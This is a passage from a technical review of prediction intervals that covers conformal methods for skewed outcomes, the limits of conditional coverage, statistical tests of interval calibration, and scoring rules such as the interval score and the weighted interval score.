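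*Conformalized Quantile Regression* tested three methods on simulated data with outliers and noise that varied with the input. The average length of the 90% prediction intervals was 2.91 using plain absolute errors, 2.86 using scaled errors and 1.99 using CQR, all with coverage between 91% and 92%. On the 11 real data sets, the average lengths, in the same order, were 2.24, 1.82 and 1.41 with random forests and 2.16, 1.81 and 1.40 with neural networks. The paper divided each outcome by its mean absolute value, so these lengths are comparable across data sets.

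The correction uses the calibration set to fix the average coverage, but it adds the same amount to every interval, so the quantile model alone determines how the intervals rank by length. If the fitted quantiles wrongly suggest that one house is easier to value than another, the first house will still have the shorter interval after the correction.

The method also guarantees only the total share of misses, which could all fall on one side. A lender worried about low prices can calibrate each end separately, so that at most 5% of outcomes fall below the interval and at most 5% above it. Separate calibration raised the average length from 1.40 to 1.58 with neural networks. Cuonzo and Deliu tested it in simulations with a skewed, heavy-tailed outcome whose long tail was on the lower side. Standard conformal intervals had satisfactory total coverage, but outcomes fell below them too often and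 above them too seldom. Separate calibration corrected this imbalance but made the intervals slightly longer.

### Calibrating ranks

Adding the same number of dollars to every interval is a crude correction, because a model's intervals may be too short by $20,000 for unusual houses but by only $5,000 for ordinary ones. Chernozhukov and colleagues calibrate ranks instead. They estimate the whole distribution of Y at each x, and the rank of an outcome is the estimated probability that Y would be at or below it. If the estimated distribution is correct, ranks are evenly spread between 0 and 1 whatever x is, so ranks from different cases are directly comparable.

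The procedure then measures how far each calibration rank is from one half and takes the k-th smallest distance. If the model is overconfident, that distance might be 0.47 instead of 0.45, and the 90% interval would then run from the fitted 3% quantile to the fitted 97% quantile. For a normal forecast, this adds about $4,700 to the length if the estimated standard deviation is $10,000, and about $18,900 if it is $40,000.

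Chernozhukov and colleagues tested the method on daily returns of the US stock market from July 1926 to June 2021. The input was recent volatility, calculated from the squared returns of the previous 22 days. In each of five successive exercises, they used a quarter of the data for fitting, a quarter for calibration, and the next tenth for testing. They then sorted the test days into 20 groups by volatility.

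Intervals from plain absolute errors had a target coverage of 90%, but they covered too many returns on calm days and only around 50% on the most volatile days. Their length was almost constant, so they were longer than the other methods' intervals when volatility was low and shorter when it was high. Calibrated ranks, with distributions estimated by quantile regression, gave close to 90% coverage throughout. A version that modelled the probabilities directly gave somewhat shorter intervals on volatile days and covered too few returns then.

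CQR and scaled errors did about as well as the calibrated ranks, with intervals of similar length. Chernozhukov and colleagues take this as a sign that a location-scale model describes these returns well. In that case, a good estimate of the standard deviation would rank the days as well as interval length does. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against using a constant length, but not against using the standard error.

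Their other experiment, on hourly wages, shows the differences between the methods more clearly because wages are skewed. It used 29,217 people from a 2012 US survey and 100 predictors derived from characteristics such as education and experience. All the methods covered 90% of wages overall. To see how coverage varied between people, Chernozhukov and colleagues used the same characteristics to predict the chance that each person's wage was covered. The last column gives the standard deviation of those chances, which would be zero if coverage did not depend on the characteristics.

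| Method | Average length, $ per hour | Variation in coverage, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Plain absolute errors | 33.84 | 11.1 |
| Scaled errors | 32.66 | 4.1 |
| CQR | 34.52 | 2.2 |
| Calibrated ranks | 34.22 | 1.8 |
| Calibrated ranks, shortest interval | 29.61 | 1.7 |

The constant-length intervals look slightly better than CQR on average length and overall coverage, even though their coverage varies five times as much. The last method is designed to give the shortest interval at each x, rather than one that leaves equal probability on both sides. Its intervals are 13% shorter than those from ordinary calibrated ranks, but at least part of that reduction comes from reporting a different type of interval rather than from better information about wages.

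### Methods for skewed outcomes

Several methods from 2026 also aim for short intervals when outcomes are skewed. In *Fast Conformal Prediction using Conditional Interquantile Intervals*, Guo, Luo and Zhou (2026) estimate many quantiles, which typically divide each predictive distribution into 100 slices with about 1% of the probability each. Slices are narrow where outcomes are dense. For each calibration case, the method starts with the narrowest slice and keeps adding the narrower of the two neighbouring slices until the interval contains the outcome. The number of slices used is the case's score, and the k-th smallest score determines how many slices to join for a new case. A refined version, CIR+, breaks ties using the width of the last slice added.

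They compared this with CQR and with conformal histogram regression, an earlier method that searches for the shortest interval in an estimated histogram. Each simulation used 5,000 cases, half for training and half for calibration. They varied the skewness by reversing the sign of some outcomes at random, which made the distribution more symmetric. The table shows average lengths of 90% intervals.

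| Skewness | Histogram | CQR | Slices | Slices, refined (CIR+) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.66 | 5.63 | 5.95 | 5.90 | 5.72 |
| 1.71 | 4.79 | 5.44 | 5.11 | 4.87 |
| 2.70 | 3.39 | 5.35 | 3.78 | 3.64 |

Average coverage was between 90.0% and 90.7% in every case. The refined intervals are 4% shorter than CQR's at the lowest skewness and 32% shorter at the highest. The histogram method gives the shortest intervals but takes more than 100 times as long to compute as CIR+. CQR is at a disadvantage in this comparison because it is designed for equal tails, while the others are designed for the shortest interval. In the earlier exponential example, choosing the shortest interval over equal tails made a 90% interval 22% shorter using the same information.

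*Skew-adaptive conformal prediction* (Marques and Graziadei, 2026) adds a third model, γ̂(x), to the scaled-error method to predict the direction of the skew from the signed errors. The interval runs from μ̂ − qσ̂e^(−γ̂) to μ̂ + qσ̂e^γ̂, where μ̂ is the forecast. If γ̂ is 0.35, the interval reaches twice as far above the forecast as below it. If γ̂ is 0, it is the ordinary scaled-error interval. The length is 2qσ̂ cosh(γ̂), so a forecast with a larger σ̂ can have a shorter interval than another, which was not possible with earlier methods in this family.

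| Data set | Skew-adaptive | Scaled errors | CQR |
|---|---|---|---|
| House prices in Ames, $ | 60,676 | 62,525 | 84,721 |
| House values in California, $ | 125,559 | 130,871 | 165,865 |
| Used car prices, $ | 52,110 | 56,061 | 75,702 |
| Diamond prices, $ | 1,114 | 1,152 | 1,515 |
| Hourly bicycle rentals | 110.5 | 127.1 | 206.4 |
| Concrete strength, MPa | 15.0 | 16.1 | 28.5 |
| Energy use, kWh | 2.27 | 2.81 | 6.62 |

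These are average lengths of 90% intervals on test data. Modelling the skew shortened the scaled-error intervals by 3% to 19%. This gain is modest compared with the difference between scaled errors and CQR. CQR's intervals were longer on all seven data sets, by 27% to 136%, a difference in the opposite direction from the earlier results.

Tuning probably explains much of the reversal. *Conformalized Quantile Regression* reports that quantile forests often give needlessly wide intervals, and counteracts this in its experiments by adjusting the fitted quantile levels. Marques and Graziadei left every model at its default settings to keep the comparison even. The earlier experiments also added a constant to σ̂, which improved the scaled-error method's performance but made its interval lengths more alike. Neither study settles which method is better in general, so forecasters would have to compare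 them on their own data.

In *Co-optimization for Adaptive Conformal Prediction*, Su, Zhou and Luo (2026) learn both the centre and the half-length of each interval. Their method alternately fits the half-length by quantile regression on the distances from the current centre and moves the centre towards where outcomes are denser. It can therefore place the interval away from the mean when the distribution is skewed.

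### Coverage on average and coverage for each case

All the conformal guarantees so far concern marginal coverage. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who gives each patient a range for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. With 95% marginal coverage, the ranges could be wrong for every patient under 25, provided they were right often enough for older patients. A young patient would want 95% coverage conditional on their exact age, history and symptoms.

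No useful method can guarantee conditional coverage without assumptions about the distribution. Barber and colleagues restate a theorem by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman: if a procedure has conditional coverage for every possible distribution, its intervals have infinite expected length at almost every x that has zero probability. When the input is continuous, every x has zero probability.

The reason is that the data cannot rule out unusual outcomes very close to x. Take a neighbourhood of x so small that the past cases almost certainly include none from it, and suppose that every outcome inside it equals some value v. This would almost certainly leave the data unchanged, so the procedure would report the same interval. To have conditional coverage, that interval must contain v with probability of about 1−α or more. But v could be any number, so the interval must contain every number with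 that probability, and its expected length is infinite. This applies even if the real distribution is smooth, because the procedure must also have conditional coverage for distributions that are not.

One trivial procedure satisfies the requirement by ignoring the data and reporting the whole number line with probability 1−α and an empty set otherwise.

Barber and colleagues then consider a weaker requirement, coverage of 1−α within every group that makes up at least a share δ of the population. A forecaster can meet it by raising the marginal level to 1−αδ, because a miss rate above α in any such group would push the overall miss rate above αδ. For 95% coverage in every group of at least 10%, the marginal level must be 99.5%. This makes the intervals 43% longer than ordinary 95% intervals if the errors are normal with constant spread, and 2.3 times as long if they follow a t distribution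 with 3 degrees of freedom. Barber and colleagues prove that no assumption-free method can do essentially better.

A forecaster can guarantee coverage for a few groups chosen in advance by calibrating each group separately, but the groups that most need their own interval often have the least data. In the house example, the six ordinary houses give k = 6 for an 80% interval, so q is $17,000. With only three unusual houses, k is 4, which is more than the number of houses, so their interval is infinite.

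Groups can also overlap, as when each group is a set of patients within some distance of one another. Barber and colleagues give a method that uses the largest q required by any sufficiently large group containing the new case. They prove that the method is efficient if the collection of groups is simple enough for the number of past cases. If the collection is too complex, the intervals are again no better than those from raising the marginal level.

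A standard error has the same problem. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) cites similar impossibility results for the conditional mean and median. The argument about a small neighbourhood also applies to σ(x), because the outcomes inside that neighbourhood could have any variance.

A forecaster who wants to say anything about a particular x has to assume that similar inputs have similar outcomes, or that some model describes how the distribution changes. Chernozhukov and colleagues prove that their intervals approach the right conditional coverage as the sample grows, if the estimated distributions converge to the true ones. The conditional results of Guo and colleagues and of Su and colleagues need comparable conditions. If the model is wrong, only the marginal guarantee remains.

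That guarantee can hold even when interval length carries no information about reliability. Suppose every forecast error is normal with standard deviation 1, and a forecaster sets σ̂ to 1 or 2 by tossing a coin for each case. With a large calibration set, the scaled-error method finds q = 1.31 and gives 90% intervals of length 2.61 or 5.23. The short ones cover 81% of outcomes and the long ones 99%, so average coverage is 90%, as guaranteed. Someone ranking these forecasts by length would conclude that half of them are twice as reliable as the rest, when all are equally reliable. The method therefore guarantees average coverage without assuming a shape for the errors, but the length of an individual interval is only as informative as the model that produced it. In this example, the forecaster could find the fault by checking the coverage of short and long intervals separately.

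## Checking whether intervals are calibrated

Forecasters can check their intervals by measuring empirical coverage, the share of known outcomes that fall inside them. Machine-learning papers often call this the prediction interval coverage probability (PICP). Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration*, say it should be very close to the stated level or marginally higher. The forecaster is overconfident if coverage is much lower than the stated level and underconfident if it is much higher.

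### How many outcomes a check needs

If each interval contains its outcome with probability p and the outcomes are independent, the number of hits in n forecasts has a binomial distribution, and the standard error of the observed coverage is √(p(1−p)/n). For 100 outcomes and 90% intervals, that is 3 percentage points. An exact binomial test at the usual 5% significance level accepts anything from 84 to 95 hits. If the true coverage is only 85%, the test detects the shortfall about one time in three. Reducing the standard error to 1 point takes 900 outcomes.

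Correlated outcomes provide less information than independent ones. If 1,000 outcomes come in 100 groups of ten that always hit or miss together, the standard error is 3 percentage points, as it would be for 100 independent outcomes, instead of 0.9. *Exact Stiefel Optimization for Probabilistic PLS* (2026) applies the exact test to a model that predicts several quantities for each sample. Because those quantities are correlated, the paper treats the p-values as a rough diagnostic and relies more on the size of the coverage gap.

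*Methods for Evaluating Value-at-Risk Estimates* (Lopez, 1998) describes a rule that US bank regulators based on this kind of count. Banks reported a 99% Value-at-Risk for each trading day, and regulators counted the misses, which were the days out of the last 250 with larger losses. Up to four misses put a bank in the green zone, and ten or more put it in the red zone, where its capital multiplier rose from 3 to 4. An accurate model has 2.5 misses on average and reaches the red zone in about one in 4,000 such periods. But a model that misses twice as often as it should still lands in the green zone 44% of the time.

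### Misses that cluster in time

If a bank ignores changes in volatility, its prediction intervals can miss the right number of outcomes over a year and still be badly wrong in turbulent weeks, when most of the misses occur. In *Evaluating interval forecasts*, Christoffersen (1998) objected that most of the literature tested only the overall frequency, even when volatility clearly varied. Christoffersen's approach requires hits, the outcomes that fall inside the interval, to have the right frequency and to be independent of each other.

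The frequency test compares how well two miss rates explain the data. If x of n intervals miss, the statistic is

2 ln{[(x/n)ˣ(1 − x/n)ⁿ⁻ˣ] / [αˣ(1 − α)ⁿ⁻ˣ]}

which is zero when the observed miss rate x/n equals α and grows as they move apart. A value above 3.84 rejects the stated level at 5% significance. The independence test uses the same kind of ratio to ask whether a miss is more or less likely just after another miss. The joint test adds the two statistics and rejects above 5.99.

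Suppose that 25 of 250 intervals at the 90% level miss, so the frequency statistic is zero. Suppose too that of the 25 forecasts made just after a miss, 8 (32%) also miss, compared with 17 (8%) of the 224 made just after a hit. The independence statistic is then 10.6, which is strong evidence that the intervals adjust too slowly to changing conditions.

However, these tests often fail to detect bad models. Lopez simulated returns whose volatility varied from day to day, with an average variance of 1.5, and tested several 99% Value-at-Risk models on them. The table shows how often each test rejected a wrong model in 1,000 simulations.

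| Model | Frequency test | Joint test |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, constant variance of 1 | 52% | 56% |
| Normal, constant variance of 1.5 | 21% | 25% |
| Student t, ν = 6, constant variance of 1.5 | 31% | 38% |
| Quantile of the last 500 returns | 23% | 33% |

The second model has the right average variance but ignores changes in volatility. The joint test is meant to detect this fault, yet it fails to do so three times in four. Only two or three outcomes in 250 days are expected to fall outside the interval, so they seldom form a cluster. At the 90% level, there would be about ten times as many.

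Independence is also the wrong requirement for forecasts made several periods ahead. Two forecasts made three days ahead on consecutive days share two days of news, so one surprise can make both miss. Askanazi and colleagues note that for forecasts h periods ahead, even an ideal forecaster's hits can depend on each other when they are up to h − 1 periods apart.

### Outcomes that are small whole numbers

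Both tests can reject perfect forecasts when the outcome is a count. Suppose a shop's daily sales of an item follow a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts, with a mean of 2. The equal-tailed 90% interval runs from 0 to 5 and has probability 98.3%. No interval of whole numbers has probability exactly 90%, and the smallest probability above that is 94.7%, for the interval from 0 to 4. Over 250 days, perfect forecasts would produce about 4 misses on average instead of 25, and the frequency test would almost certainly reject the equal-tailed intervals. If the mean drifts, the excess coverage changes too, so the misses may also cluster.

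Brehmer and Gneiting consider testing whether coverage is at least 90%, instead of exactly 90%, but such a test could never detect intervals that are too long. When a forecaster publishes the whole distribution, it is better to compare the hits with the probability that the distribution assigns to each interval, here 98.3%.

### Misses above and below

Total coverage can hide an imbalance between misses above and below the interval, as it did for the ±1.96σ range of a lognormal outcome. Forecasters who report equal-tailed intervals should therefore count the two kinds of miss separately. If 9 of 10 misses are above the interval, the imbalance is hard to blame on chance, because a split at least that uneven would occur only about 2% of the time if misses were equally likely on either side. This check does not apply to shortest intervals, whose misses need not divide evenly.

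Forecasters who report intervals at several levels can also plot the observed coverage against the stated level. Pernot (2023), in *Validation of uncertainty quantification metrics*, calls this a calibration curve. It would show when a forecaster has wrongly assumed normal errors and the intervals have the right coverage only near the 95% level.

### Coverage within groups

Because average coverage can hide faults that cancel out, Pernot recommends checking coverage separately for different input values and for different interval lengths.

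Grouping by length and grouping by input detect different faults. The forecaster in the earlier example set interval lengths by tossing a coin. Only grouping by length reveals this, because the coin tosses don't depend on the input and coverage is 90% at every x. Intervals of constant length form a single length group with the right coverage, so only grouping by input can show that they fail for unusual houses.

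Coverage estimates from small groups are noisy. *Colorful Pinball* (2025) aims for hundreds of cases in each group, to measure coverage to within about a percentage point. A common summary is the average absolute difference between each group's coverage and the target. For perfectly calibrated 90% intervals, chance alone makes this average difference about 5 percentage points with 20 cases per group and 1.2 with 400.

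Looking for the worst group adds another bias. If a forecaster divides 1,000 perfectly calibrated 90% intervals into ten groups, the worst group will typically have coverage of about 85%. Worst-slab coverage searches far more groups. It projects the inputs onto many random directions and finds the range of values with the lowest coverage among those that contain a minimum share of the cases. *Conformal Prediction Assessment* (2026) describes the remedy, which is to find the worst slab in one part of the data and measure its coverage in another.

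Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) avoid fixed groups in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* by training a classifier to predict, from the inputs, the chance that an interval will contain its outcome. If coverage is 90% at every input, no classifier can do better on average than always answering 90%. A classifier that does better on cases it was not trained on is therefore evidence that coverage is not 90% everywhere, and the size of its advantage gives a lower bound on how far coverage strays from the target. In one example, intervals from a conformal method that ignored differences between inputs had an estimated average gap of 7.6 percentage points between coverage and target.

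In their experiments, modern classifiers detected faults much more readily than fixed groups did. But a weak classifier can miss a real fault, so a result near zero does not prove that coverage is right everywhere. The classifier also uses only the inputs it is given, so it could catch the coin-toss forecaster only if those inputs included the interval's length.

### Checking standard errors

One way to check standard errors directly is to compare the mean squared error with the mean variance, which is the average of the squared standard errors. The two should be about equal if the standard errors are right.

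This comparison ignores which standard error belongs to which forecast. Pernot shuffled the standard errors of 5,000 simulated forecasts, which made them useless for individual cases, but the ratio of the error variance to the mean variance was still 0.98, close to its target of 1. The mean squared z-score (ZMS) is a stricter check. A z-score is an error divided by its own standard error, and the ZMS should also be about 1. The variance of the z-scores, which nearly equals the ZMS when errors average zero, was 53.8 for the shuffled data.

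A few extreme errors can strongly influence both checks because they square the errors. Among 1,000 forecasts, one error of 50 standard errors adds 2.5 to the ZMS but changes the coverage by at most 0.1 percentage points. Coverage depends only on whether each outcome falls inside its interval, not on how far outside it falls, so its standard error for n forecasts can never exceed 0.5/√n. The variance of the ZMS depends on the fourth power of the errors and is infinite if they follow a t distribution with 4 or fewer degrees of freedom.

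With well-behaved errors, the ZMS is the more sensitive check. Suppose there are 200 forecasts and every stated standard error is 10% too small. The table shows how far each statistic would be from its target on average, in units of its own standard error under correct calibration.

| Error distribution | ZMS | Coverage of ±1.96σ |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Student t, ν = 5 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

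Coverage loses information by ignoring the size of each error, but it gains from that once the tails are heavy.

### Pernot's tests on simulated and real data

Pernot (2024) studied the weakness of squared errors in *Negative impact of heavy-tailed uncertainty and error distributions*. The ZMS and the comparison of mean squared error with mean variance led to conflicting conclusions about calibration for five of nine data sets from chemistry and materials science. Removing the 5% of forecasts with the largest standard errors brought the results closer for three of those five. A very large standard error inflates the mean variance but barely affects the ZMS, because it usually produces a small z-score.

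Pernot then simulated forecasts with correct standard errors, using 1,000 data sets of 5,000 points for each setting. The test calculated a 95% confidence interval for each statistic by bootstrapping (repeatedly resampling the data) and passed the data set if the interval contained the target. A sound test would pass about 95% of these data sets.

When the z-scores were normal, the ZMS test passed 95% of the time, no matter how much the standard errors varied. The test comparing mean squared error with mean variance passed less than 80% of the time in the most extreme setting. When the z-scores followed a t distribution, both tests became unreliable below about 6 degrees of freedom, and at 2.1 they passed only about 65% of the time. The bootstrap intervals were too narrow because resampling cannot produce extreme values that are not in the sample.

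The opposite failure appeared in a collection of 33 data sets on materials properties that Jacobs and colleagues published with random forest predictions. In one set, five extreme errors among 5,905 cases raised the ZMS to about 820. The set still passed because the confidence interval for its ZMS was wide enough to include 1. Those five errors could change the set's coverage by less than 0.1 percentage points.

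Later that year, in *On the good reliability of an interval-based metric to validate prediction uncertainty*, Pernot (2024) used coverage instead. The data sets contained standard errors but no intervals, so Pernot took ±1.96σ as the 95% interval (the "2σ rule"). For t distributions with more than 3 degrees of freedom, this interval's coverage is within about half a percentage point of 95%, and Pernot found that t distributions fitted the z-scores well in nearly all the sets. A set passed if the confidence interval for its coverage overlapped the range from 94.5% to 95.5%.

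Pernot excluded sets whose squared z-scores were too skewed for each check to be reliable. The table compares the results for all 33.

| | ZMS passed | ZMS failed | ZMS could not test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage passed | 11 | 2 | 5 | 18 |
| Coverage failed | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Coverage could not test | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 13 | 4 | 16 | 33 |

The coverage test was usable on 23 sets and the ZMS test on only 17. The two tests agreed on 13 of those 17. The five sets that failed the coverage test had slightly too much coverage, at most 97%, so a practical user might accept them anyway.

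Coverage at ±1σ exceeded the 67% target in every set, as one would expect if the errors have heavier tails than the normal distribution. The 2σ rule therefore does not justify converting these standard errors into intervals at other levels.

Pernot also divided each of the 18 sets that passed into 20 equal groups by standard error. Few groups failed. The worst set had four failures, and its standard errors between 0.2 and 0.3 were consistently too small. Grouping by standard error reveals little about coverage for different kinds of material. In an earlier study of 13,885 molecular energies, Pernot found an average ZMS of 0.96, but the standard errors were probably too large for light molecules and slightly too small for heavy ones.

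These results are good evidence for checking forecasts by counting hits, but weak evidence against reporting σ. The forecasts were standard errors, and most of those that Pernot could test passed. He could not test ten of the 33 sets because of a limit in converting σ to intervals. If the forecasters had supplied 95% intervals directly, counting hits would have been valid for every set, however heavy the tails.

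### Later comparisons of the checks

Wibbeke and colleagues' conclusion seems to favour the variance. They compared 13 measures of calibration on 26 data sets, including some they had deliberately miscalibrated, and found that the measures often contradicted each other. The two they rated most dependable were the expected normalized calibration error (ENCE) and a measure that combines coverage with length. The ENCE groups forecasts by their standard errors, finds the percentage gap between the root mean variance and the root mean squared error in each group, and averages the gaps. Wibbeke and colleagues criticise coverage on its own because a forecaster can raise it just by widening the intervals.

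Wibbeke and colleagues compared how measures rank data sets, while Pernot wanted a test that a single data set could pass or fail, so their findings conflict less than they seem to. The ENCE has no fixed target for such a test, because even perfectly calibrated forecasts have a positive ENCE, whose size depends on the data and the grouping. *Validation of ML-UQ calibration statistics using simulated reference values* observes that, because some popular statistics lack a target, researchers almost never establish whether forecasts are calibrated. Simulating perfectly calibrated forecasts can supply a target, but the result may depend on the assumed shape of the errors, and intervals are meant to avoid that assumption. Pernot also warns that grouping by standard error does not remove extreme errors, so the ENCE remains vulnerable to them.

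*Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models* (2026), which concerns models that analyse optical pulse signals, recommends the expected normalised calibration error (ENCE) when forecasts report a variance, and coverage when they report an interval. *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025), on the same kind of signals, suggests that coverage measures could be useful when data contain significant outliers, because they count only whether each value falls inside its interval.

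### Perfect coverage from useless intervals

According to the same evaluation, forecasts can be perfectly calibrated even when they are independent of the outcomes. A valuer could give every house in a country the same interval, from the 5% to the 95% quantile of all sale prices. Its coverage would be 90%, even though it uses no information about the individual house. Checking coverage separately by district or floor area would reveal the problem.

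The trivial procedure described earlier, which reports an infinite interval with probability 90% and an empty one otherwise, would also pass that check. Its misses would not cluster, and its coverage would average 90% in every district and at every floor area. Replacing the empty intervals with tiny ones, placed absurdly high or low with equal probability, would balance the misses on the two sides. Grouping the intervals by length would reveal the problem, because coverage would be 100% for the infinite intervals and 0% for the others.

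Intervals can pass all these checks and still be longer than necessary. Suppose two valuers know the district and floor area of each house, but only one has inspected its condition. If the checker has no data on condition, both valuers' intervals can show 90% coverage in every group, whether houses are grouped by district, floor area or interval length. The valuer who inspected the houses will generally have shorter intervals, but coverage alone doesn't show this.

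## Scoring intervals for sharpness and calibration together

A check has to reward short intervals as well as correct coverage if it is to credit the valuer who inspected the houses. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, propose that forecasters maximise sharpness subject to calibration. Sharpness is how concentrated the forecasts are, and it can be measured from the forecasts alone, for example by average interval length. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so it also depends on the outcomes.

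They illustrate the principle with a simulation of 10,000 forecasts. Each time, the computer draws a number μ from a standard normal distribution and then draws the outcome from N(μ, 1), a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. Four forecasters predict the outcome:

- The ideal forecaster knows μ and reports N(μ, 1).
- The climatological forecaster ignores μ and always reports N(0, 2), the long-run distribution of outcomes.
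- The unfocused forecaster reports an equal mixture of N(μ, 1) and a copy shifted by 1, up or down at random.
- Hamill's forecaster, named after a meteorologist's example, chooses at random between N(μ, 1) shifted up by 0.5, the same distribution shifted down by 0.5, and an unshifted normal with standard deviation 1.3.

| Forecaster | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average length of 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|
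| Ideal | 90.0% | 3.29 |
| Climatological | 90.7% | 4.65 |
| Unfocused | 90.1% | 3.68 |
| Hamill's | 89.5% | 3.62 |

Coverage hardly distinguishes the four forecasters, and the results at the 50% level are similar. Their intervals differ more in length. The climatological intervals are 41% longer than the ideal ones because they include uncertainty about μ, which the ideal forecaster doesn't have.

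The principle depends on how strictly one defines calibration. Gneiting and colleagues conjecture that a sufficiently calibrated forecaster cannot be sharper than the ideal one. But they construct forecasters who have the right average coverage at every level and are sharper than the ideal one.

### How coverage and average length can mislead

Judging intervals by length alone rewards overconfidence. A forecaster with normal errors can cut the length by 59% by relabelling 50% intervals as 90% intervals, or to zero by reporting single numbers. Many researchers therefore compare lengths only among methods with the right average coverage, which prevents these tricks but not all others.

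Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, tested three kinds of 95% interval on a simulated series whose volatility changes. If the latest value is x, the next is normally distributed with mean x/2 and standard deviation |1 + x/2|. The first interval uses the correct quantiles at each x, the second is the same at every x, and the third has the shortest average length possible for 95% average coverage.

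| Interval | Coverage | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Correct quantiles at each x | 95.01% | 4.00 |
| Same interval at every x | 95.08% | 5.45 |
| Least average length | 94.98% | 3.79 |

The third interval is the shortest because it covers too few outcomes in the most volatile cases. Lengthening an interval slightly adds coverage in proportion to the density at its ends, and that density is lower when the outcome is more volatile. Intervals with 95% coverage on average are therefore shortest when they cover more than 95% of outcomes in calm cases and less than 95% in volatile ones.

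In this example, the third interval extends √(2 ln(7.36/s)) standard deviations either side of the mean. Its coverage is 98% when s is 0.5, 95% when s is 1 and 73% when s is 4. Its length peaks when s is about 4.5, then falls, and the interval is a single point once s reaches 7.36. Anyone using length as a measure of reliability would therefore rank the most volatile cases as the most reliable.

Randomizing intervals can also reduce their average length without lowering coverage. Min, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Coverage-Length Metric in Conformal Prediction*, imagine two doctors whose records show that 60% of patients recover within 4 years and 80% within 5. Alice tells every patient "0 to 4 years". Bob tells three quarters of patients, chosen at random, "0 to 5 years" and tells the rest that they will recover immediately. Both have 60% coverage, but Bob's intervals average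 3.75 years, compared with 4 for Alice's.

Reporting empty intervals at random and wider ones otherwise doesn't always reduce the average length. If the errors are normal, each further point of coverage requires more extra length than the last, so the average increases. But Min and colleagues shortened average lengths this way in a simulation with two-peaked noise, where raising the coverage adds little length once an interval spans both peaks. In the earlier example with peaks at −3 and 3, the 90% interval has length 6.64. Reporting a single point 7% of the time and a 96.8% interval otherwise keeps the coverage at 90% and reduces the average length to 6.44.

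Some researchers combine coverage and length into one number. Khosravi and colleagues proposed the coverage width-based criterion (CWC), which is

CWC = L if coverage is at least 1−α, and L(1 + e^(ηd)) otherwise,

where L is the average length, d is the shortfall in coverage and η is a positive number chosen by the user. Lower values are supposed to be better.

*Discussion of “Prediction intervals for short-term wind farm generation forecasts”* (Pinson and Tastu, 2014) shows that useless intervals can score better than perfect ones on the CWC. Its example is an outcome between 0 and 1 with density 12(x − ½)², which is highest at the two ends. The correct equal-tailed 90% interval runs from 0.017 to 0.983, so its CWC is 0.966. A forecaster who reports the whole range from 0 to 1 90% of the time and the single value 0.5 otherwise also has 90% coverage, but gets a lower, and therefore better,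 CWC of 0.9.

The formula has two further faults. Because the penalty multiplies the length, a forecaster who always reports a single number gets a CWC of zero, the best possible value, however poor the coverage. The criterion also at least doubles as soon as coverage falls below the target, so one extra miss in a thousand forecasts can reverse a comparison. Khosravi and Nahavandi (2014) replied to the criticism in *Closure to the Discussion of “Prediction Intervals for Short-Term Wind Farm Generation Forecasts”*. The criterion still appears in the literature, and *Distribution-Aware Conformal Prediction* (2026) mentions it but considers the interval score a closer fit.

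### The interval score

The interval score adds a penalty for each miss to the interval's length. It follows from the pinball loss used in quantile regression. Let l and u be the ends of a 1−α interval, reported as the α/2 and 1−α/2 quantiles. If the outcome y is inside the interval, the two pinball losses add up to

(α/2)(y − l) + (α/2)(u − y) = (α/2)(u − l).

If y is above u, they add up to

(α/2)(y − l) + (1 − α/2)(y − u) = (α/2)(u − l) + (y − u),

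and the case below l is the mirror image. Multiplying by 2/α gives the interval score:

(u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which y misses the interval).

For a 90% interval, 2/α is 20. If the interval runs from 10 to 20 and the outcome is 15, the score is the length, 10. If the outcome is 23, the score is 10 + 20 × 3 = 70, which is worse because lower scores are better.

Each pinball loss is lowest on average at the true quantile, so the forecaster minimises the expected score by reporting the true equal-tailed interval. A score with this property is called proper.

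Gneiting and Raftery trace the interval score to Dunsmore (1968) and Winkler (1972). Other scores also reward forecasters for honestly reporting equal-tailed intervals. But Brehmer and Gneiting prove that, apart from trivial rescaling, the interval score is the only one of the usual form that treats misses on both sides alike and stays the same when the interval and outcome shift by the same amount.

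The tricks described above can be detected with the score. The next table compares the correct equal-tailed intervals with the shorter intervals. The first row comes from Gneiting and Raftery's simulation, with the scores halved because the values in their report are twice what the formula gives. The scores in the other two rows are exact long-run averages.

| Example | Correct: length | Correct: score | Trick: length | Trick: score |
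|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing volatility, 95% | 4.00 | 4.77 | 3.79 | 5.32 |
| Two peaks, 90% | 6.64 | 6.88 | 6.44 | 10.70 |
| Pinson and Tastu's outcome, 90% | 0.966 | 0.983 | 0.900 | 1.650 |

For the four simulated forecasters, the long-run scores of the 90% intervals are 4.13 (ideal), 4.58 (unfocused), 4.61 (Hamill's) and 5.83 (climatological). Hamill's forecaster has shorter intervals than the unfocused one but a slightly worse score, because its misses add more to its score. Gneiting and colleagues used two scores for whole distributions, and both rank Hamill's forecaster ahead of the unfocused one. Every proper score ranks the ideal forecaster best, but proper scores can differ in how they rank two flawed forecasters.

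Several forecasting competitions use the interval score. Brehmer and Gneiting list the Global Energy Forecasting Competition, the M4 and M5 competitions and the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, some of which use it in scaled or implicit form. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (2024) applies it to 90% intervals for the number of deaths in armed conflicts.

Epidemic forecasters usually score intervals at several levels together. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, describe the weighted interval score for this purpose, and *EpiFlow* (2026) calls it the de facto standard in the field. With K intervals and a median m, it is

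[½|y − m| + Σ (αₖ/2) × (interval score at level 1−αₖ)] / (K + ½).

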